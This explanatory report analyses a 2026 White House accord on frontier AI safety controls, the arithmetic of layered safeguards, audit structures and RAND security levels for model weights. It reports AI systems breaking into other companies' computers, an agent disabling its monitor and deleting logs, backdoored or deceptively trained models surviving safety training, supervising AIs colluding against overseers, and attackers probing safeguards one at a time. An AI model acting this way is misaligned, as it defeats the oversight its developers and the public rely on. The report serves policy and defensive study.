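# Voluntary commitments to layered safety and security controls for frontier AI

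## What did the AI companies promise?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a one-page voluntary agreement about the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed it in Washington on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board of directors. The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

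Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Unlike the others, Nvidia mainly sells chips, which the other companies use to train their models. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and the White House has since listed the company as SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives of the software company Palantir among those who attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft and Amazon are therefore outside the Accord, although they are two of the largest distributors of other companies' AI models, selling access to them through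 their cloud services.

The name is a little misleading. Philosophers and computer scientists usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. On the day of the signing, the president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*. The commitments themselves concern "frontier models".

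A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the class changes every few months. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until its output fits the data and the goals they have chosen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's safety measures.

Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developer and users intend and stays within what they allow. It is separate from capability. Two models might be equally good at breaking into computer networks, but one does so only when a security team asks it to test the team's own network, while the other does so unasked. Alignment matters most for agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. A person can ignore bad text from a poorly aligned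 chatbot, but a poorly aligned agent can delete files or break into a network before anyone has read its output.

### The text of the Accord

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* both reproduce most of the page, with near-identical wording. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out what each signatory will do:

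1. Implement "robust internal controls" that "monitor" what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while they are in training and once they are deployed. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of the areas to watch. The company will also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. "Empower an internal team" to ensure that all the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company remedies any issues.
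3. Partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will carry out independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. Designate "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee will oversee the teams that operate the controls and the internal and external auditors and evaluators, receive reports from all of them, and ensure that the company remedies the issues they identify.

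The companies promise controls that "monitor" biological, chemical and cyber dangers in general. They promise to "ensure" an outcome only for the model's own conduct, namely that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. They have therefore undertaken to watch for requests for help with a chemical weapon, but they do not explicitly promise that the model will refuse. The preamble calls for processes and controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". This could generously be read as a promise to refuse, but it is a general aim stated before the list of what each company will do.

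The internal team and the external auditor both check whether a control is "operating as intended", so they judge it against the company's own intention. Suppose a company designs a monitor to review one in every thousand sessions in which an agent works unsupervised. If the monitor does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Nothing in the text clearly obliges anyone outside the company to ask whether one in a thousand is enough.

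The commitment on outside scrutiny also gives companies a choice, since they can keep it by hiring either an external auditor or an external evaluator. An auditor checks controls against stated criteria and reports an opinion, while an evaluator tests what a model or a safeguard does, for instance by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it.

In addition to the four layers, the companies promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for the safety of their systems. They also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and say they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them.

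The Accord is soft law, a term for written commitments or standards that set expectations but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but according to the legal analysis in National Law Review, it creates no federal requirement, carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no certification process. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

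### Earlier promises

Before the Accord, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments in July 2023 from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies also agreed to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at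 which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. The Accord is more specific than these documents about who checks the controls, down to a committee of the board. It is less specific about theft, since none of its four layers mentions model weights, and it has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

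Some of the signatories had asked for more only two weeks earlier. In mid-September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that he argued the most effective route was to regulate every frontier AI company in the United States, with mandatory transparency, third-party audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". The Accord includes outside audits, but as a voluntary measure, and has no provision for embedded evaluators. It also doesn't address the pace of development, as the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus immediately pointed out. Amodei told reporters on the day of the Accord that how to address the risks was "still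 under discussion".

### The dates set in December

The page the companies signed in September has no deadlines. The deadlines came on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the main points of the White House statement that followed. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives more of the statement's passage on the technical controls.

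| Due | What the companies will do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "agreed" (CNA's verb) |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | "agreed" (CNA's verb) |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for internal technical controls | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place | "committed" |
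| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim" |

The board meeting is the only item the six companies describe as an aim rather than a promise. This is strange, because the meeting requires no new technology, only a few of a company's own directors. Perhaps some of the companies have to appoint independent directors first.

More important, I think most readers would miss that the technical controls themselves have no date.

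Only a roadmap for these controls is due at the end of December. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still be building its monitoring of agents. The "minimum internal standards" due a month later come closer to requiring working controls, but a standard describes what a control has to achieve, and a company can adopt it before the control works.

The deadline for hiring the auditor is 31 December and the deadline for the standards is 31 January, so the auditor may have no agreed criteria to audit against for the first month. This need not be a problem, since auditors spend the start of any engagement learning how the client works. Neither CNA nor Sputnik gives a date for a first completed assessment.

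The wording also changed between September and December. Under the Accord, an outside party assesses whether controls operate as intended. In the December statement, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous monitoring of the models themselves. The Accord also refers to models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement says "unexpected". If a developer's agents have already escaped their test environment once, the developer might well expect another escape, which would then be unintended but not unexpected. This is probably loose drafting rather than a change of policy, but an auditor would have to know which word applies.

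Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. Crowell & Moring describes its task as coordinating federal policy and reporting on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline. The force has no stated power to inspect a company or reject its auditor.

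### What the text leaves undefined

A reader checking a year from now whether a company had kept its promises would have trouble with at least six points.

- "Robust". The text has no measure of how strong a control must be, or against whom. A lock that keeps out a curious customer may not keep out a foreign intelligence service.
- "Alignment". There is no definition and no test. The companies each have their own ways of measuring it, and a model can behave well in a test and differently in use.
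- "Independent". The word describes the auditor, the auditor's assessments and the board committee. National Law Review finds no auditor qualifications and no independence standards, and no role for the government in choosing or approving the auditor. A company may select and pay its own. That does not make a meaningful review impossible, the same analysis adds, but it leaves the credibility of the review hanging on safeguards that nobody has yet written. Stock exchanges have rules on when a director counts as independent; the Accord adopts none of them.
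- Which models the promise covers. "Frontier" comes with no threshold, whether in computing power or in dangerous ability. Crowell & Moring points to a further ambiguity in "training and deploying": few companies train frontier models, while a great many deploy them in products of their own. It is also unclear whether a model counts as deployed when a developer's own staff use it before any public release.
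- What the public gets to see. The companies have not promised to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may have to rely on each company's own account of how its audit went. The roadmap due in December is the one document they have agreed to announce.
- Who may stop a release. The internal team and the board committee both have to make sure that issues are "remediated", and the preamble adds "promptly". Neither receives an express power to delay a launch. National Law Review observes that a company can have an enormous financial incentive to deploy a model quickly even when tests have turned up unresolved risks, and that the Accord prescribes nothing for the committee to do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

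Critics pointed out these gaps within days. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance and privacy law, noted that the text neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets the companies define safety on their own terms and attaches no consequences to a breach. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

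The charge that the Accord's promises can't be measured is partly right. A promise is measurable, roughly, if two strangers with the same evidence would agree on whether the company had kept it. They could agree on whether a company has an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. They would have no such clear way to judge whether the controls are robust, whether the auditor is independent enough to deliver bad news, or whether the team has the power that "empower" implies. The December dates mostly concern the parts that were already measurable. By February, an outsider should be able to tell whether the structures exist, but will know much less about whether they work.

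The companies answer that the detail will come later. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves standards and best practices to the regular meetings. There is a respectable argument for this approach, because frontier models change within months and numerical requirements written in September 2026 might have been obsolete by the following summer. National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model.

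That is a good defence of a short text, but a weaker one of letting the six companies write the standards by which their own conduct would be measured. The meetings also raise questions under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, because rivals are agreeing on how they will operate. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Cautious lawyers might prefer standards that are general, or that each company adopts separately.

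In the December wording, "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum that all six companies share, or a separate minimum that each sets for itself. With a shared minimum, an auditor could compare Google's controls with OpenAI's and find that one falls short. If each company sets its own, auditors could only check whether a company does what it intended to do.

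## What is a layer, and when are several safer than one?

According to Republic World, the Accord's signatories wrote that their four layers would together give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. How much confidence the layers deserve depends on what each one does. Safety writers use "layer" for at least three different things, only one of which can stop an accident.

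A barrier stands between a danger and the harm it could do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A filter may block the question, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to, and another filter may block the answer before the person sees it. Any one of these barriers can prevent the harm, so the person has to get past all three. Engineers call this defence in depth.

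A check tests whether a barrier works. An engineer who sends test questions through the filter every Monday is doing a check, and so is an auditor who reads the engineer's records. Neither stops the person asking about nerve agents, but either might discover that the filter has let everything through since the last software update.

A tier sets how strict the barriers have to be. For example, a company might let any of its researchers copy the weights of a weak model, but require two people to approve any access to the weights of a strong one.

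| | What it does | Example | What one more of them adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Stops a harm or makes it less likely | A filter on a chatbot's answers | Another chance to stop the same harm |
| Check | Finds out whether a barrier works | A weekly test of that filter | Earlier or more trustworthy news that the barrier is broken |
| Tier | Sets how strong the barriers must be | Two-person approval for the most capable models | A closer match between danger and precaution |

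Of the Accord's four layers, only the internal controls can block harm. The internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee check whether those controls work and press for repairs. The Accord has no tiers, and a company could truthfully claim all four layers with one barrier or twenty. A customer who hears "four layers" could easily assume there are four barriers.

The line between barriers and checks can blur. A monitor that only records what an agent does is closer to a check, but it becomes a barrier if its alarm halts the agent. A board committee that held back a release would also act as a barrier, because it would prevent any harm the model might have done in public, though the signatories did not expressly give their committees that power.

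### Several barriers in a row

The best-known illustration of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. Dung and Mai explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In their example of nuclear power, operators need a plant that runs reliably, surveillance to detect problems, and emergency plans for problems that still occur.

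The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) reported that AI developers were combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists typical safeguards from the report's 2026 edition: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and marking AI-generated material so its origin can be traced. These marks mostly help people investigate an incident afterwards, so they do not prevent the first harm.

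That edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recommends defence in depth because a second safeguard may still prevent harm when the first fails. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which quotes the passage, the report also cautions that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that there is limited evidence of how well they work in real conditions.

The case for several barriers is mostly arithmetic. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, meaning that one failing doesn't change the chance that another fails, then all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). In Dung and Mai's more extreme example, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single technique that fails once in a hundred.

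But if the ten techniques always fail on the same occasions, the chance that they all fail is still one in ten. The single better technique would then be a tenth as likely to fail as the ten combined.

### When one cause breaks several barriers

Real barriers usually fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers call a single fault that disables several protections at once a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most widely used approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

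Fleming split a component's failures into those that it suffers alone and those that come from a shared cause. The Greek letter β (beta) is the shared part as a fraction of the whole. He worked with failure rates, but the same split serves for probabilities. If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The left term is the probability of a shared-cause failure, which the model assumes makes every barrier fail. The right term is the probability that all the barriers fail separately. With three barriers, *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. This is roughly ten times higher than if the barriers were independent, even though each barrier still fails 10% of the time.

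| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The right-hand column can never fall below 1%, however many barriers the company adds. A fourth barrier lowers the figure only from 1.07% to 1.01%, so it is hardly worth adding. Halving the shared part of the failures would lower the figure to about 0.6% with only three barriers.

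Under these assumptions, the last of the three barriers normally fails 10% of the time, but about 59% of the time once the other two have failed. Two failures in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence, so a shared cause is probably at work.

A tenth is at the high end for physical equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, that yields values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. With β at 30%, the three barriers would all fail about 3% of the time. All these values rest heavily on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report the complaint that the scores in the IEC checklist look a bit arbitrary. Its designers also had hardware in mind, and a filter and a refusal that depend on similar language models might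 well share more of their failures than two pressure sensors do.

The model probably overstates the effect of a shared cause, because a real one may disable two barriers and spare the last. It still gives a developer a reason to look for shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is the common feature that exposes all the barriers to that fault. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location.

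An AI developer could have most of these at once. If one team writes a list of forbidden chemistry topics, and the company uses it to train the model's refusals and to build both of its filters, then a new class of toxin missing from the list will get past all three barriers. The omission is the root cause and the shared list is the coupling factor. Choosing the wrong tier can cause a similar failure, since a company that underestimates a model will apply the weaker version of every barrier. Coupling can also occur across companies, for instance when several use the same contractor.

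The remedies are to keep barriers separate, make them different in kind, and keep the design simple enough that nobody overlooks a connection between them. These can conflict. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. For a chatbot, a sensible compromise might be one filter that reads text and one control that doesn't, and so isn't affected by clever wording, such as verifying a customer's identity before giving access to advanced biology features.

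Engineers also distinguish common-cause failures from cascading ones, in which one failure causes the next. An agent that obtained an administrator's password might use it to switch off the monitor and then delete the logs. Barriers with nothing else in common could still fail this way if the same administrator account controls them all.

### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai asked this about seven techniques for making a model safe through its training or design. They listed seven conditions that might defeat such a technique, then reasoned through whether each condition would defeat each technique. They ran no experiments and call their analysis highly exploratory.

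The most worrying overlap is among three techniques that are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. A variant replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. For example, a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour might fool the human raters, the AI rater and the weak supervisor.

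Some experiments support the worry. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, who studied models with a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training, applied together, could fail to remove it. Dung and Mai also cite Betley and colleagues, who trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated areas. So a single round of later training may undo good behaviour that several earlier techniques helped produce.

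The overlap is only partial. One of the more promising pairs is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions clearly threatens both: a model learns to behave well in training and then behaves differently in new situations. Researchers don't yet know whether debate works in practice.

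The techniques with the fewest weaknesses on Dung and Mai's list also cost the most money or reduce performance the most. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept this "safety tax", because they would risk falling behind competitors. If they are right, a company that chooses its own layers will tend to choose techniques that are cheaper or reduce performance less, and these fail in the same ways.

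This analysis can't supply a value for β, because two techniques might share five weaknesses that almost never matter, or just one that matters every week. Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring, testing and governance controls, which make up most of what the Accord covers. They call these controls promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. That seems to me right only up to a point, because a monitor built from a copy of the model it watches might share many of that model's blind spots.

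One of their recommendations holds despite these doubts. Suppose a company has a barrier that fails 10% of the time and can afford one more. One option fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing barrier fails too. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing barrier. Both barriers would fail together 5% of the time with the first option, but only 2% with the second. Anyone who tests safeguards one at a time would recommend the first option, even though the second is safer.

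### Attackers who look for the holes

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that the Swiss cheese model comes from the study of accidents, where nobody is trying to line up the holes. An attacker is trying to line them up, and can try again after each failure.

Repeated attempts alone can make an attacker likely to succeed. If three independent barriers together let through 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes a thousand different attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With the shared cause from the earlier example, the attacker reaches the same chance after about 93 attempts.

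Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the error messages show which barrier blocked each attempt, and a trick that beats one barrier still works when combined with tricks that beat the others. The attacker can then work on the three barriers separately, so the attempts needed for each barrier add up rather than multiply. At about ten attempts per barrier, the attacker needs around thirty in all instead of a thousand.

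The model itself might even be the adversary. Dung and Mai include collusion among their seven conditions, where an AI that a company uses to supervise another AI could cooperate with it against the people in charge.

Extra barriers are still useful, even though the objection shows that nobody should multiply their failure rates and treat the result as the risk of attack. Each one slows the attacker, and failed attempts leave evidence. A company can return the same generic refusal whichever barrier blocks a request, which makes it harder to get past the barriers one at a time. It can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after twenty suspicious requests, that account's chance of success is about 2% with the independent barriers and about 19% with the shared cause of failure. Some attackers will open new accounts, so the limit works only as well as the company can recognise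 them.

This reply holds only if the attacker has to go through the company's own systems. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can try as many prompts as they like without anyone counting them.

### What the checks add

Companies usually organise the people who oversee risky work using the three lines model, also called the "three lines of defense". Despite that name, the lines are roles for people, not barriers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) explains how AI companies could adopt the model.

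- The first line consists of the people who build the product and manage its risks. In an AI company these are researchers, product managers and the executives above them.
- The second line consists of risk specialists who advise those people, monitor their work and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well everyone else is managing risk.

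The board sits above them, and there may be external auditors outside the company. The Accord's layers roughly follow this scheme, although the signatories didn't specify whether their internal team belongs with the risk specialists or with internal audit. Some writers on banking have proposed a fourth line of external auditors and government supervisors who work closely with internal audit. The Accord includes an external auditor but no government supervisor.

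The three lines model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and most listed companies now use it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal audit professionals said their organisation followed it. In 2022 he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, though the technology companies seemed to have internal auditors.

The model's popularity is not evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk, partly because it is hard to run a randomised trial on a company's structure. Critics say that people in the first line have often had stronger incentives to pursue profit than to be cautious, and that risk specialists may sit too close to them or lack the expertise to challenge them. They also say the model gives a false sense of security, because dividing responsibility among several people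 leaves nobody really in charge. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not consider them reasons to reject the model. He thinks it is more useful for an AI company to ask how to implement it well.

It is easier to calculate how much a check would help than to predict whether an organisation will do it. Suppose a monitor for agents breaks silently about once a year, so that its status light stays green but it raises no alarms. If someone tests it every three months, the break will on average fall halfway between two tests, and the monitor will stay broken for about six weeks, or 12% of the year. With monthly tests, it will stay broken for about two weeks, or 4% of the year.

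*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a companion set of slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the general rule that the average share of time a control is down equals its failure rate times the interval between tests, divided by two. This approximation works only when failures are much rarer than tests. For a yearly test it gives 50%, which is too high because a broken monitor can't break again until someone repairs it. The fuller formula in the slides gives about 37%.

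The calculation generously assumes that the monitor is equally likely to break at any time, that every test finds every break, and that repair is immediate and complete. If each quarterly test caught only half of the breaks, the average break would last four and a half months. A repair that took a month would add roughly 8% of the year without a working monitor, unless the company stopped the agents in the meantime.

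Lundteigen and Rausand are also writing about safety systems needed less than once a year, such as a valve that keeps a tank from overflowing. A monitor for AI agents may be needed every hour. Being down for 12% of the year would then mean about six weeks in which everything that only the monitor would have caught gets through, rather than a 12% chance of trouble.

A filter that stops 90% of harmful requests when it works, but is down for 12% of the year, stops about 79% of them overall. Monthly tests would raise that to about 86%. The Accord's three checking layers reduce harm in the same way, by keeping the barriers closer to their best performance, so multiplying them in as three more barriers would be a mistake.

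Checks can have common causes of failure too. Schuett mentions that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. If an external auditor relies on the specialists' records, and the board relies on the auditor, all three could miss a gap in the original records. Even perfect records would not expose a barrier that was too weak by design. Rausand and Lundteigen count a faulty specification among the root causes that can exist before a system goes into operation. The Accord's internal team and auditor both judge controls against the company's own intention, so both could miss such a fault.

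## How is a model protected from theft and tampering?

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's filters, monitors and account limits, and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. The thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

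Tampering changes the model instead of copying it. Someone who can alter the weights, the training data or the surrounding software might plant a backdoor, such as one that makes a coding assistant insert a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears. After theft or tampering, the developer still has a model that seems to work, so it may not notice the attack for a long time.

### Five levels of attacker

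No company can defend equally well against an amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence agency, so each has to decide which attackers it means to keep out. RAND's researchers defined security levels (SLs) that the industry can use to describe that decision. They interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Each level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

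| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access control, encryption, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, physical login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, restricted tools for researchers, an insider-threat programme |
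| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | A network cut off from the outside world, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one for which someone "could plausibly" make that claim. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, had minor disagreements about SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a standard, so a company that says it is "at SL3" has not passed any RAND test.

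The 38 methods include bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strength against one method does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a company could encrypt its main copy of the weights and still have the model stolen because a researcher left a second copy on a test server.

In 2024, RAND sorted attackers by the people, skill and money behind an operation, but AI agents are changing what a small group can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws on their own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, also expects AI to empower less well-resourced attackers. If this is right, a criminal gang may soon be able to do some of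 what only states could do in 2024, and a company that doesn't improve its security would then rank lower on RAND's scale.

### What stands between a thief and the weights

The cheapest measure is to keep few copies of the weights and know where they all are. At SL2, the company stores the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and logs every sensitive access. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot make more copies at will. This stops a thief from bypassing the well-guarded copies and stealing a forgotten one. Because a company cannot guard a copy it doesn't know about, most other measures also depend on this one.

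Many break-ins start with a stolen password. At SL2, RAND calls for hardware keys, small physical devices that employees need in order to log in. A remote attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password still can't log in without the device. The key offers less protection if the attacker has already taken over the employee's computer, so RAND also calls for fresh authentication for every sensitive action, or after about a minute.

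From SL3 upwards, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so that a single corrupt employee or hijacked account cannot change it alone. RAND stresses that no emergency override may bypass this rule. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could still propose a change and quickly approve it, so at SL4 RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give colleagues time to see the change and object.

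Researchers need to work with the weights every day, so they are harder to lock out than outsiders. RAND proposes letting them use the weights without being able to read them, through software that offers only certain operations. Such software is hard to design because even a function that returns only one weight can expose the whole model if someone calls it billions of times. RAND also suggests limiting the number of people with flexible access: 100 who may run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 who may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 who may copy them. Some of its experts thought a model couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

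An insider-threat programme covers the people who still have authorised access. It includes background checks, repeated screening and an easy way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of smuggling out data, people had noticed warning signs before the arrest. A reporting channel might have helped in those cases, but in most of the others it seems there were no warning signs or nobody noticed them.

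Thieves can also get in through suppliers. At SL3, anyone whose staff, code or services could touch sensitive material must be about as secure as the AI company, and RAND applies this principle even to air conditioners. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model. Using a model through someone else's account is less serious than taking its weights, but a contractor with deeper access could expose the weights too. OpenAI said in August that it would give its outside testers recommended security controls for running higher-risk evaluations of its model Astra.

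Intrusion detection is meant to catch attackers who get past some of these barriers. Software looks for unusual traffic, long connections or a sudden jump in the data leaving a server. A company may also plant a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open, so any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Many of RAND's experts considered such traps ineffective, though Anthropic planned to use them.

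Companies test these defenses by hiring outsiders to attack them, which is called penetration testing. RAND's requirements for these tests get much stricter at higher security levels. At SL2, an accredited firm is enough. At SL3, an elite team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, because a real insider would have them. At SL4, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and tries to get data out, while a program inside the secure area repeatedly attempts to copy itself to the internet.

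RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To count as independent, each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others, so layers that share one administrator's account count as one. If any layer fails in a test, the whole system is considered to have failed.

### How fast can the weights leave?

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond before the theft is over, and limiting the connection's speed gives the security team more time to do so. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in a data centre, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At a limit of 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

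However, the thief may not need the whole terabyte. Storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits, shrinks the file, and the model still performs decently. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and some of these might be dangerous on their own. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take a 100-gigabyte version |
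|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the full size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the full size a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The two lowest limits are examples from RAND, which suggests 1% a year for one kind of researcher access at SL3 and 5% a year for all continuous connections at SL4. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 13 kilobits a second. After two years of undetected theft at that rate, a thief would have a compressed copy of the model, but newer models would probably have long overtaken it.

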